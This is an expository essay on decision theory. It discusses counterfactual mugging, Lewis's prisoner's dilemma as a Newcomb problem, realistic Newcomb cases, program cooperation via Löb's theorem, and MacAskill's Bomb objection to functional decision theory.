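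Consistency over time provides a better argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's plans. People often decide in advance what to do if they learn something. You might decide to go home if the grocery shop is closed. If you find it closed and stand outside waiting, something has gone wrong, unless you have learned something else or changed what you want. Before the toss, a causal decision theorist would want to pay if the coin landed tails. When it lands tails, she refuses, even though she has learned only what her plan already allowed for and still wants only money.

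She can answer that before the toss she was evaluating a gamble that included a chance of $10,000. Now only the losing part remains, so her reason for the plan has gone. By contrast, your reason for planning to go home if the shop was closed depended only on what would be true in that case, so it still holds when you find the shop closed. The argument from consistency therefore shows that she and her earlier self rank paying differently, but it needs a further premise to show that she should follow the earlier ranking.

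Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely "counterfactual benefit" is an example of winning. The question is awkward for proponents of FDT who judge a theory by how well its followers do. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, which is addressed to people who would pay, asks where the 0.5 in their calculation comes from. That was the right probability for heads before Omega reported the result, but using it now gives weight to an outcome that the woman knows did not occur.

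Because the sum is only $100, paying may seem more reasonable than it is. Suppose instead that Omega asks for your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed heads. Most people would choose in advance to risk a hand for an equal chance of being saved from certain death. A committed updateless agent must then give up the hand after tails, though she gains nothing by it. Someone who would pay $100 but keep her hand has not accepted the principle behind the argument for paying.

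### A digit of pi

If the woman should decide from her earlier point of view, we still have to settle how much of what she now knows she should set aside. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to someone who would hand over $100 when it was even. Unlike the coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently, so the only earlier point of view she can take is one from which she did not yet know the digit.

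How Omega makes this prediction matters. Suppose the player is a program that works out the digit and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega runs the program unchanged, Omega sees it pay and gives it $10,000. If the digit is even, the program refuses to pay and loses nothing. To block this trick, Nesov's Omega first replaces the step that works out whether the digit is odd with the opposite of the correct answer, then sees what the program does.

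One commenter objects that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if the digit were different, because the result depends on how Omega edits it. The commenter also asks whether Nesov would pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0 and, if so, how Omega would work out what he would do if 0 were odd. With a coin, Omega can run the program with "tails" as its input. With the digit, Omega could run the program after telling it that the digit is even. This works only if the program accepts the claim without checking it, because a check would show that the claim is false.

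The edited program also raises the earlier worry about simulations. An agent that finds the digit to be even cannot tell whether the digit really is even or Omega changed the agent's code to produce that result. If the agent treats both as possible, it has a reason to pay without ignoring anything it knows.

So this version is incomplete until someone specifies how Omega constructs the case that didn't happen. Suppose Omega does it by telling the program the digit, and the player trusts Omega. The original disagreement then returns in a more extreme form. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the judgment that an agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay. That seems right, since the digit is as unpredictable to such an agent as a coin flip. But *Should logical probabilities be updateless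 too?* points out that consistency over time then seems to require the agent to keep paying after it has become much more powerful, even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

Some will take this as a reason to give up the demand for consistency. Others will want to limit the demand to facts that the agent learns by observation rather than calculation. They would need to explain why an agent should keep its plan after learning how a coin landed but not after calculating a digit.

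### A game that pays on both sides

Chris Leong, who had been sceptical about paying Omega, changed his mind because of a symmetrical version of the game that he and another forum writer invented independently. In this version, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the player $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

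| Policy | The coin lands heads | The coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, someone who always pays gets $9,900 and someone who never pays gets nothing. A payer therefore doesn't have to justify using a probability of ½ for a coin that has already landed. Leong concludes that an agent should care about what she would have done in the situation that didn't arise.

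In a discussion of *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, Campolo objected that once the player sees heads, her best result is $10,000, which she gets if she refuses and is someone who would have paid on tails. Leong answered that a player who refuses because she has seen heads would also refuse on seeing tails, so she ends up with nothing. Campolo replied that this assumes she must choose one policy at the beginning and keep to it, and that nobody has explained where the assumption comes from. They did not reach agreement.

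Leong is surely right that an ordinary player will reason the same way after either result, but that can justify paying without any updateless choice. An evidential decision theorist who sees heads treats paying as evidence that she would have paid on tails, so she expects $9,900 from paying and nothing from refusing. She pays to get money in the actual world. A causal decision theorist treats the prediction as fixed and refuses, because paying costs $100 whatever Omega predicted.

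In the original mugging, nobody who pays gets anything back, and the same evidential decision theorist refuses. So the symmetrical game does not show that she should give weight to a result she knows did not happen. Leong later accepted a similar objection and suggested changing the game so that Omega asks for $200 on tails. A player who paid on one side would then be less certain to pay on the other, which weakens the evidential reason to pay but also makes it harder for Omega's player to count on the $9,900.

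The original mugging also makes sense as a game between two selves. The tails self decides whether to pay, and the heads self only receives the money. If each cares only about her own winnings, the tails self refuses. The pair then get nothing when they could have had $9,900, which is unsurprising because selfish players often do badly as a group. On this view, the theorem about free information gives the wrong answer for the mugging because it applies to a decision involving one person, and the mugging involves two people.

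The driver's two selves shared a trip and a payoff. In the mugging, only one of the two selves ever exists, so it is easier to see why the tails self might not care about the other. But before the toss there was one woman, who wanted money and did not mind whether she got it after heads or after tails. Modeling her as two selfish players means assuming that after the toss she should care only about the result that occurred, and an updateless agent would reject that assumption.

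## Prisoner's dilemmas between similar players

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that ordinary life contains choices with the same structure as Newcomb's problem, because another person can fill the predictor's role without predicting anything. If he is right, critics who want decision theory to deal with situations that really arise can't ignore Newcomb-like problems just because nobody has met a predictor like Omega.

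In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same deal. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing as defecting.

### The other prisoner as predictor

Lewis replaces the sentences with money. Each prisoner may take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and each gets a million dollars if and only if the other leaves the thousand. For either of them, the results are:

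| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the four sums in Newcomb's problem, and the other elements match too:

| Newcomb's problem | Lewis's prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| The player may take a visible $1,000 | The prisoner may take a visible $1,000 |
| She gets the million if the forecast is one box | She gets the million if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 |
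| She cannot influence the forecast | She cannot influence the other prisoner |
| The forecast is usually right | The two prisoners usually choose alike |

Lewis argues that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, with the other prisoner's choice serving as the forecast. He reaches this conclusion by removing details of Newcomb's story that don't affect the player's decision. The forecast need not come before her choice, as long as she cannot influence it. Nobody has to believe the forecast either, since a machine could run some process that tends to match her choices and pay out according to the result. The process could be to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. Even a poor replica will do if it matches her more than 50.05% of the time, and the easiest poor replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such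 as the other prisoner.

Some people take one box because one-boxers usually find the million. Others cooperate because a like-minded partner will probably cooperate too. Lewis calls these "one opinion in two guises" and rejects both. He would take the thousand even if he were certain that his partner would choose as he did, because taking it would not change his partner's choice.

Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double throws a stone whenever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causing for getting things done. A causal decision theorist would say that if Leslie had not thrown his stone, the double would have thrown one anyway and the two halves would no longer have matched.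 Leslie and the causal decision theorist disagree about what to hold fixed, as one-boxers and two-boxers do.

The online essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues for cooperation without assuming that the players are replicas. If both players are rational and know it, the essay argues, they will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. But if defecting is rational, both players will defect, and their choices will still match. The conclusion that each should cooperate follows only if each player treats the other's choice as varying with her own, which causal decision theorists refuse to do.

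### How alike the players must be

Lewis chose sums that make a little similarity go a long way. In a more usual version of the game, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *m* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as she does, whichever choice that is. Then:

EV(cooperate) = 3m + 0(1 − m) = 3m

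EV(defect) = 1m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

EDT recommends cooperating if 3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, that is, if *m* is above 5/7 (about 71%). CDT recommends defecting whatever *m* is, because defecting earns her 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects.

Suppose that a proportion *s* of the people she might be playing against think exactly as she does, and the rest cooperate half the time whatever she does. Then m = s + (1 − s)/2, which is more than 5/7 only if *s* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. In Lewis's game, *s* only has to be slightly more than 0.1%. According to EDT, a player who believes that one stranger in 900 thinks exactly as she does should therefore cooperate in Lewis's game but defect in the usual one. Identical twins might be similar enough for the usual game, but two people who merely have the same job or education probably aren't.

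EDT can recommend defecting even when a prisoner is nearly certain that the other will choose as she does, because her choice may be no evidence of the other's. Suppose nine people in ten defect, each for their own reasons. Two strangers then choose alike 82% of the time, but each has a 10% chance of meeting a cooperator whether they cooperate or defect. Cooperating is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so EDT recommends defecting. Sobel raised this kind of case against Lewis in 1985.

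Lewis could accept this. He says in a note that if the prisoners are too unlike each other, or the payoffs are unfavourable, every theory recommends defecting, though he would still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem. He is right that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", but it doesn't follow that conflicts between EDT and CDT are common too.

Many everyday dilemmas also recur between the same people, which can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. Suppose the other player cooperates until she defects and then defects for ever, and after each round they play again with probability *c*. Always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − c) to her and always defecting is worth 5 + c/(1 − c), so cooperating is better if *c* is more than ½. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) uses results about repeated games to explain both intuitions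 about Newcomb's problem. It recommends taking one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it happens once. This may explain why some people favour one box, but the player in Nozick's version of the problem chooses only once.

### People sorted by character

One way to make players similar is to sort them. A November 2025 online argument that reliable prediction removes free choice included such a dilemma. An algorithm has tracked people for years and put predicted cooperators and predicted defectors in separate groups. The members of each group then choose without talking. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some defect, the defectors get $200 each and the others get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

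A causal decision theorist defects, because the groups are already fixed and defecting never pays less than cooperating. (If everyone else in her group defects, she gets nothing either way.) The case for cooperating is that cooperators are usually in groups where people get $100, and defectors in groups where people get nothing.

The story doesn't specify the size of the groups or the algorithm's accuracy, and EDT's answer depends on both. Suppose half of people have each character, one person in ten acts out of character, and the player doesn't know which kind of group she is in. In a group of two, the other member cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% if she cooperates and 18% if she defects. The expected value of cooperating is $82 and that of defecting is $36, so EDT recommends cooperating.

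In a group of ten, cooperating pays only if all nine others cooperate too. If people's lapses are independent of one another, the probability of this is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so cooperating is worth about $35 on average. Defecting pays $200 unless all nine others also defect, so it is worth about $130 on average. Both theories now recommend defecting, although the algorithm is as accurate as before. EDT would recommend cooperating only if the algorithm were right at least about 96% of the time.

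The dilemma's inventor also recommends defecting, again on the ground that a player who can choose freely can fool the predictor.

### Elections, exams and a marriage proposal

People often propose voting as a real-life example. *Newcomblike decision problems*, a wiki page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls it perhaps the most realistic one, because a large electorate probably includes people who resemble the voter. Her own vote is very unlikely to change the result, but it may be evidence that people like her are voting too. If a win for her candidate is worth 1,000 times the trouble of voting, EDT recommends that she vote if voting raises her probability of a win by more than 0.1 percentage points.

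It is hard to know whether it does. If her voting is a sign that conscientious people are voting, it is also a sign that her opponents' conscientious supporters are voting. The philosopher Arif Ahmed cites a survey of students before a Canadian referendum in 1992, in which those who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those who planned to vote No did. The students' plans and expectations were correlated, but some may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win.

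A 2011 forum post by SilasBarta, *Realworld Newcomblike Problems*, proposes many more examples, including shoplifting and cheating in exams. He argues that you could not benefit from showing your ability in a test unless you were willing to give up an undeserved high score. But many people cheat and still benefit from tests. One reply in the post's discussion is that cheating is a matter of degree, and test-takers could always cheat more than they do. Still, one student's cheating has almost no effect on how much employers trust exam results. Under EDT, preserving that trust would give her a reason not to cheat only if her cheating were good evidence about how much thousands of other people cheat.

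A commenter in the forum thread *Newcomb-like problem* suggests a stricter test, under which a problem is Newcomb-like if the payoff still depends on the agent's state of mind once we know what she does. Newcomb's problem qualifies because a player who takes both boxes does much better if she had the character of a one-boxer. Cheating on an exam qualifies if the teacher watches honest-looking students less closely, but not if an examiner looks only at the answers, since a cheat's mark then doesn't depend on her character.

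The marriage proposal in *Newcomb's Problem Happened to Me* comes closer. Joe wants to marry Kate but also wants to be free to leave her later, and she is good at predicting whether he would. According to the post, he adopted a moral commitment never to leave her and then proposed sincerely. He made this commitment before she answered, so a causal decision theorist could recommend the same thing. To distinguish the theories, we would need to ask what Joe should do if he wanted to leave years later, but by then the marriage would have given him many other reasons to stay or go.

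*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, concludes that the theories rarely disagree, and that changing other parts of the description can often resolve the cases where they do. Joe's proposal and the repeated dilemma support this, since stating when the choice happens or whether it will happen again removes the conflict.

A person can face a Newcomb problem without a real predictor, because EDT and CDT both work from what the agent believes. Calvinists who think God has already decided who will be saved may take resisting temptation as a sign that they are among the saved, although it cannot change God's decision. They face this problem even if their theology is false. Schwarz describes a laboratory version in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. You swallow a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you an opaque box and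 a transparent box containing $10, and tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill. The opaque box now contains $1,000 if you took only that box yesterday, and nothing if you took both. The money goes to your favourite charity, and you have often seen the experimenter correctly foresee other people's choices.

The other people could be paid actors, but Schwarz thinks many people in this position would still be more than 80% confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. Under EDT, such a person should take one box if she thinks that, whichever option she chooses, there is more than a 50.5% chance that she chose the same one yesterday. She is in effect playing with a copy of herself from the day before.

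### Bermúdez's denial

José Luis Bermúdez denies that an ideal agent can face a Newcomb problem. Spencer notes that the other contributors to Ahmed's 2018 essay collection either assume or argue that such problems are possible. The disagreement is partly about what to call a Newcomb problem. According to Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez accepts that voters and Calvinists face the choices others call Newcomb problems, but he uses the term only when EDT and CDT disagree about a choice. He thinks they won't disagree in realistic cases.

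His first argument extends the tickle defence. Before deciding, a voter can learn a great deal about other people's plans and her own wish to vote. Once she has used this information, voting gives her no new evidence, so EDT and CDT give the same advice. Bermúdez adds that the agent in a Newcomb problem is supposed to be able to see for herself that EDT and CDT conflict. To work out both recommendations, she must know her own beliefs and desires, so a cause that acts through them is not hidden from her.

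Schwarz objects to a similar assumption in Ahmed's work, arguing that decision theory requires an agent to choose the best act given her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do reliably without knowing what they were. Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for cases like the smoking lesion but thinks it can fail for prisoner's dilemmas, because two people may resemble each other in how they reason or carry out their decisions. A prisoner can know exactly what she wants and still learn something about her partner from the conclusion she reaches. Such prisoner's dilemmas are the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed accepts, and Schwarz agrees with him that neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong in them.

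Bermúdez's second argument is against Lewis. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player must take all four outcomes seriously. If the players are confident that they will choose alike, they can ignore the two outcomes in which they choose differently, so they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. If they lack this confidence, they don't face a Newcomb problem.

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) replies that Lewis never required such confidence. With the usual payoffs, suppose the players have a 75% chance of choosing alike, whichever choice each makes. EDT then recommends cooperating, which has an expected payoff of 2.25 against 2 for defecting, while CDT still recommends defecting. But one pair in four will contain a cooperator and a defector, so neither player can ignore those outcomes. Bermúdez's argument therefore works only if the players are almost certain to choose alike.

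Bermúdez also says that the prisoner's dilemma is a game between players whose choices are independent, while Newcomb's predictor isn't really a player, because it has no preferences about the outcome and its action simply follows from what it expects the player to do. The 2023 article answers that a predictor could prefer to be right. Even if Bermúdez is correct about how game theorists use the word "game", that doesn't tell two similar prisoners whether to confess.

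### Copies and programs that read each other

Two copies of a computer program always make the same choice if they receive the same input and use no random numbers. In the usual game, each copy then gets a payoff of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. CDT recommends defecting, because neither copy's output causes the other's. If the input includes which player each copy is, the program could cooperate as player one and defect as player two.

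Trading programs already interact with copies of themselves when many investors use the same one. A program that ignores thousands of near-identical copies will forecast prices badly. But CDT and EDT both allow it to use its own likely behaviour to forecast theirs, and disagree only about how it should compare its options.

Programs can also coordinate by reading each other's code. The simplest method is to cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical, but then one extra space could prevent cooperation. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither may ever finish.

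The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied a program that looks for a proof instead. As Campolo describes it in *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, the program searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It might seem that two copies would each wait for the other and both defect, but in fact they cooperate. The reasoning, leaving aside the limit on length, goes like this:

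1. Let C be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.
2. If there is a proof of C, both programs will find it and cooperate, so C will be true.
3. Anyone who can read the code can prove step 2, so there is a proof that if C is provable, then C is true.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that whenever there is a proof of this kind, there is also a proof of C itself.
5. The programs therefore find a proof of C, and both cooperate.

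Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, because a real program cannot search for ever.

If the proof system proves only truths, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But if its opponent always cooperates, the program proves this and cooperates too, getting 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Campolo says it is debatable whether this is the right choice, and that the result is not a claim about whether the program is rational.

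The result also doesn't favour EDT over CDT. A causal decision theorist choosing a program to play against Critch's would submit a copy of it, because Critch's program reads its opponent's code and responds to it. This is an engineering question, like the question of which program to submit to Newcomb's predictor. A prisoner in a cell cannot show her reasoning to her partner, so a causal decision theorist would still advise her to confess.

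## Bomb and the objection to abnormal cases

Disputes about prisoners, voters and trading programs are hard to dismiss as fantasy because all three exist, but one of the starkest arguments against functional decision theory (FDT) uses a case that nobody will ever face. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines the last person in the universe, who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

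A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the woman to forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that she would choose Right, it put a bomb in Left. If it forecast that she would choose Left, it put nothing there. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts, and it left a note saying that it forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. The woman has a happy life, she will never meet anyone again, and nobody will ever again base anything on a forecast of what she does.

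Under CDT and EDT, she pays the $100. Under FDT, she takes the bomb, for these reasons:

1. The forecast and her act both depend on what her decision function gives out when she sees the bomb and the note.
2. Suppose it gives out "Right". Then the predictor almost certainly planted the bomb, and she pays $100.
3. Suppose it gives out "Left". Then the predictor almost certainly left the box empty, and she takes it for nothing. There is one chance in 10²⁴ that she burns.
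4. So it gives out "Left", unless her life is worth an enormous amount to her.

To find out how much, let V be the value of her life in dollars.

| | Average cost before the forecast | Cost once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | V/10²⁴ | V |
| Take Right | about $100 | $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy in advance if V/10²⁴ < 100, or V < $10²⁶. The world produces roughly $10¹⁴ worth of goods and services a year, so her life would have to be worth a trillion years of that output before she should take Right under FDT. If she values it at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her a hundred-thousandth of a trillionth of a dollar on average. If she held that no sum of money is worth any risk to her life, then under FDT she should pay the $100, but she would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100, since crossing a road is far more dangerous than one chance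 in 10²⁴ of dying.

MacAskill thinks only the second column of the table matters. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each act would bring should choose the act with the best result. Someone who pays Omega after the coin has landed tails also breaks this principle, but she loses only $100, whereas breaking it in Bomb kills her.

Abram Demski replied that the woman is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. As he did when he questioned the smoking lesion as a test case, he asks how agents come to be in the situation, and he would judge a way of choosing by how well it does over that whole process. Suppose 10²⁴ women who would take Left go through the predictor's procedure. On average one burns and the rest save $100 each, whereas if they would all take Right, nearly all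 of them pay the $100.

The comparison with the gambler is flawed because he complains after losing his money, when he can do nothing about it, while the woman has not lost anything yet and can still walk away for $100. A gambler who could cancel a losing bet after seeing the dice would do so.

MacAskill also objects that judging acts by earlier probabilities gives silly advice about ordinary choices. In his example, someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that she should choose avocado if her act is judged by her earlier probabilities. This objection fails because the best plan by those probabilities was to eat whichever she turned out to like. What she does if she likes hummus has no effect on what she would get if she liked avocado. In Bomb, however, what the agent does on seeing a bomb affects how likely there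 is to be one, so the best plan and the best act can differ.

### What more detail changes

One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that FDT's advice depends on what the simulated woman saw, which MacAskill does not say. If she saw that Left was empty, she took it, since it was free. The predictor then forecast Left and would normally have put no bomb there. So a real woman who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and she can take Right without giving up anything in the other cases. Her policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it is not costs $100 once in 10²⁴ times. All three theories recommend this policy, so this version of the case is not a paradox.

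If the simulated woman saw a bomb and a note, FDT recommends Left, but a woman who sees them may then wonder whether she is the simulation. The same commenter argues that someone who cares only about herself should still take Right. If she is simulated, the simulation will end whatever she does, and if she is real, Left will kill her. Updateless choice cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thinks this is a problem for humans but not for AI systems, since nobody has a good reason to build one that is selfish in this way.

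If she cares about the real woman instead, ordinary causal reasoning can support either choice. If she expects to take Left, the real woman almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who does see one is almost certainly the simulation and can save the real woman $100 by taking Left. If she expects to take Right, the real woman sees the bomb too, so a woman who sees it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then carry an even chance of burning someone to death, which far outweighs an even chance of saving $100, so the reasoning favors Right.

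The predictor's method also matters, because FDT ignores a forecast that is merely correlated with the agent's choice. Nobody could reach an error rate of one in 10²⁴ from facts such as age or nationality, so Bomb's predictor must have followed the woman's reasoning very closely. But MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems carry out the same reasoning. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two machines compute the same function if people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it as we do, and nothing inside the machines determines which.

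Demski answers that we need facts about which computation a system is running for other purposes too, such as deciding whether it is suffering. If he is wrong, FDT might have no answer even given a complete physical description of the predictor. That would be a gap in the theory that adding details to the story could not fill.

It is also unclear whether anyone could believe the story. The predictor's record could not establish its error rate, because making 10²⁴ forecasts would take about 32 million years at a billion a second. The woman would have to trust the predictor's design, and a little distrust changes FDT's advice. Suppose that, before she saw the boxes, she thought there was a one in 50,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who tossed a coin. A policy of taking Left would then carry about a one in 100,000 chance of meeting a bomb. If her life is valued at $10 million, that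 policy costs $100 on average, the same as taking Right. If she were any more suspicious, even FDT would advise taking Right.

We can remove all these doubts by stipulating that the predictor used a description of the woman's mind, without simulating anyone, to work out what she would do if she saw the bomb and the note. We also stipulate that the error rate is as stated, that she has always been certain of it, and that she cares only about her own life and money. Followers of all three theories then accept every entry in the table, but followers of CDT and EDT take Right, while followers of FDT take Left. As with counterfactual mugging, no further fact about the boxes or the predictor would resolve their disagreement.

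### Judgments far from experience

Some people respond that a theory need not give the right answer in such a strange case. One reason is that our judgments about such cases may be worthless. We learned to judge choices in a world without infallible forecasters, and nobody has an intuitive sense of a one in 10²⁴ chance.

Moral philosophers have the same dispute about cases involving ray guns and imaginary creatures. Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, distinguishes two objections to such cases. The first is that moral principles are for guiding action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. He thinks this objection is importantly flawed. The second is that we cannot apply our moral competence to outlandish cases. He finds this plausible, though he does not think the competence itself is limited to our world. He thinks we cannot judge these cases because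 we fail to imagine them properly.

If Elster's point carries over to judgments about rationality, the remedy is to make Bomb easier to imagine. Suppose the predictor is wrong once in a hundred times, and instead of a bomb, Left contains a device that will charge the woman's bank account $5,000. A policy of taking Left costs her $50 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs about $99, so FDT recommends Left. She looks into the box and sees the device. If she takes Left, she loses $5,000, and if she takes Right, she loses $100.

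These sums and a forecaster who is right 99% of the time are easy to imagine. It still seems to many of us that she should pay the $100, though we feel this less strongly when she doesn't risk burning to death. So some of Bomb's force probably comes from horror at that death, but the disagreement does not depend on astronomical numbers.

Strange cases are useful because they separate things that usually occur together. A person who sticks to a plan that hurts her normally gains something later, such as a reputation for keeping her word. When we approve of her, we may be approving of the plan, her act, or what she will gain from it. MacAskill makes the woman in Bomb the last person in the universe so that we have only the plan and the act to judge.

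*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) defends such methods and compares criticisms of imaginary cases to social scientists' criticisms of experiments. An experiment lacks internal validity if something other than the factor under study produced the result, and it lacks external validity if the result does not hold elsewhere. The article accepts that imaginary cases can have both faults but denies that this is a decisive reason not to use them. Horror at burning threatens the internal validity of Bomb, and the version with the bank account helps check for that effect.

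### Tuning a rule to rare cases

Another objection is that adjusting a rule until it gives the right answer in abnormal cases may make it worse in common ones. This is a sound objection for the engineering question, and it can count against FDT as well as for it.

A designer might build a $10 million robot that follows FDT and sometimes encounters bombs. Once in a trillion encounters, the robot wrongly concludes that an accurate predictor placed the bomb after forecasting its choice, and it picks the bomb up. These errors cost an average of 10⁷ × 10⁻¹² dollars, or a thousandth of a cent, per encounter. Following FDT saves the robot $100 whenever it actually faces such a predictor, so the savings cover the cost only if at least one encounter in ten million involves one. In a world like ours, the designer should leave out the reasoning about predictors and program the robot never to pick up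 a bomb.

MacAskill illustrates the general point with chess. The rules define winning as checkmating the opponent's king. A player who thought only about that definition would do badly, so players rely on advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. Unlike the definition, the advice doesn't have to cover every position, only those a player is likely to reach. Similarly, a criterion of rightness answers the act question, and a decision procedure answers the engineering question. The best procedure varies with the world, and for a human brain it would not be CDT, EDT or FDT, which all require far too much calculation.

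He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares call an act right if it conforms to the best procedure. He would rather use CDT to assess acts and characters separately. Before the forecast, the woman does best to become someone who would take Left, but once the bomb is there, she does best to take Right.

A procedure can therefore fail in Bomb and still be the right one to build. A criterion of rationality can't be excused in the same way, because the formulas for CDT, EDT and FDT cover any acts, states and values and aren't limited to normal conditions. Anyone who added that limit would have to say which conditions are normal and what it is rational to do in the others. CDT also needs no tuning to give its answer in Bomb, which follows from the same calculation as its advice to step around holes in the pavement.

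An online defender of FDT uses a lottery to argue that rare failures should not count. A ticket costs $100 and has one chance in 10²⁴ of winning a million dollars. You should not buy it, even if, unknown to you, it is going to win. That is right, but the woman in Bomb knows she is in the rare case. If a reliable source told you that the ticket would win, you should buy it, however unlikely that was beforehand.

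### Fair problems

The remaining complaint is that anyone can invent a case in which a given theory does badly. A predictor could torture everyone who follows CDT, or everyone who follows FDT, so failing in some imaginary case proves nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases that reward or punish people for how they decide. They claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. But the predictor in Bomb, like Newcomb's, reacts only to what people would choose, so if Newcomb's problem is fair, Bomb is too. MacAskill's objection rests on the judgment that a particular act, with known results, is irrational, not on how much FDT's followers earn on average.

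Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while followers of other theories may win. The game seems to treat her unfairly, even though its outcome depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

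Campolo raises a more basic difficulty in *Decision Theory is multifaceted*. The definition of fairness refers to the agent's behavior in "the dilemma at hand", but nobody has said where a dilemma begins and ends, or whether the behavior is an act or a policy. In Bomb, if the dilemma starts when the woman reaches the boxes, the outcome depends on both her act and where the bomb already is, so the problem is not fair. If it starts before the forecast and her behavior is her policy, the outcome depends only on that policy, apart from the predictor's rare mistakes. Calling Bomb fair therefore assumes the earlier starting point, and the two sides disagree about whether to adopt it.

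In his 2018 post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the word "depends". A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the player cannot control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent test by which FDT always does best in fair problems.

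Demski instead defines a precise class of problems: single-player games that can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree does not record how the player reasons, so it cannot represent a problem that punishes her for her reasoning. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value from the root of the tree. Game theorists often also require a policy to be the best one from each later point, but Demski drops this requirement. His definition removes the vagueness, but MacAskill would keep the requirement, because it implies that the woman should take Right when she sees the bomb.

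### Blackmail and transparent boxes

Schwarz had already made the same kind of objection with less unusual cases. In one, you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you make a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" when you are already being blackmailed.

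He also discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The player sees $1,000 in one and $1,000,000 in the other, so she knows that taking both would get her $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should leave the $1,000. Judged in advance, that policy beats taking both by about as much as one-boxing beats two-boxing in the evidential calculation for the original game.

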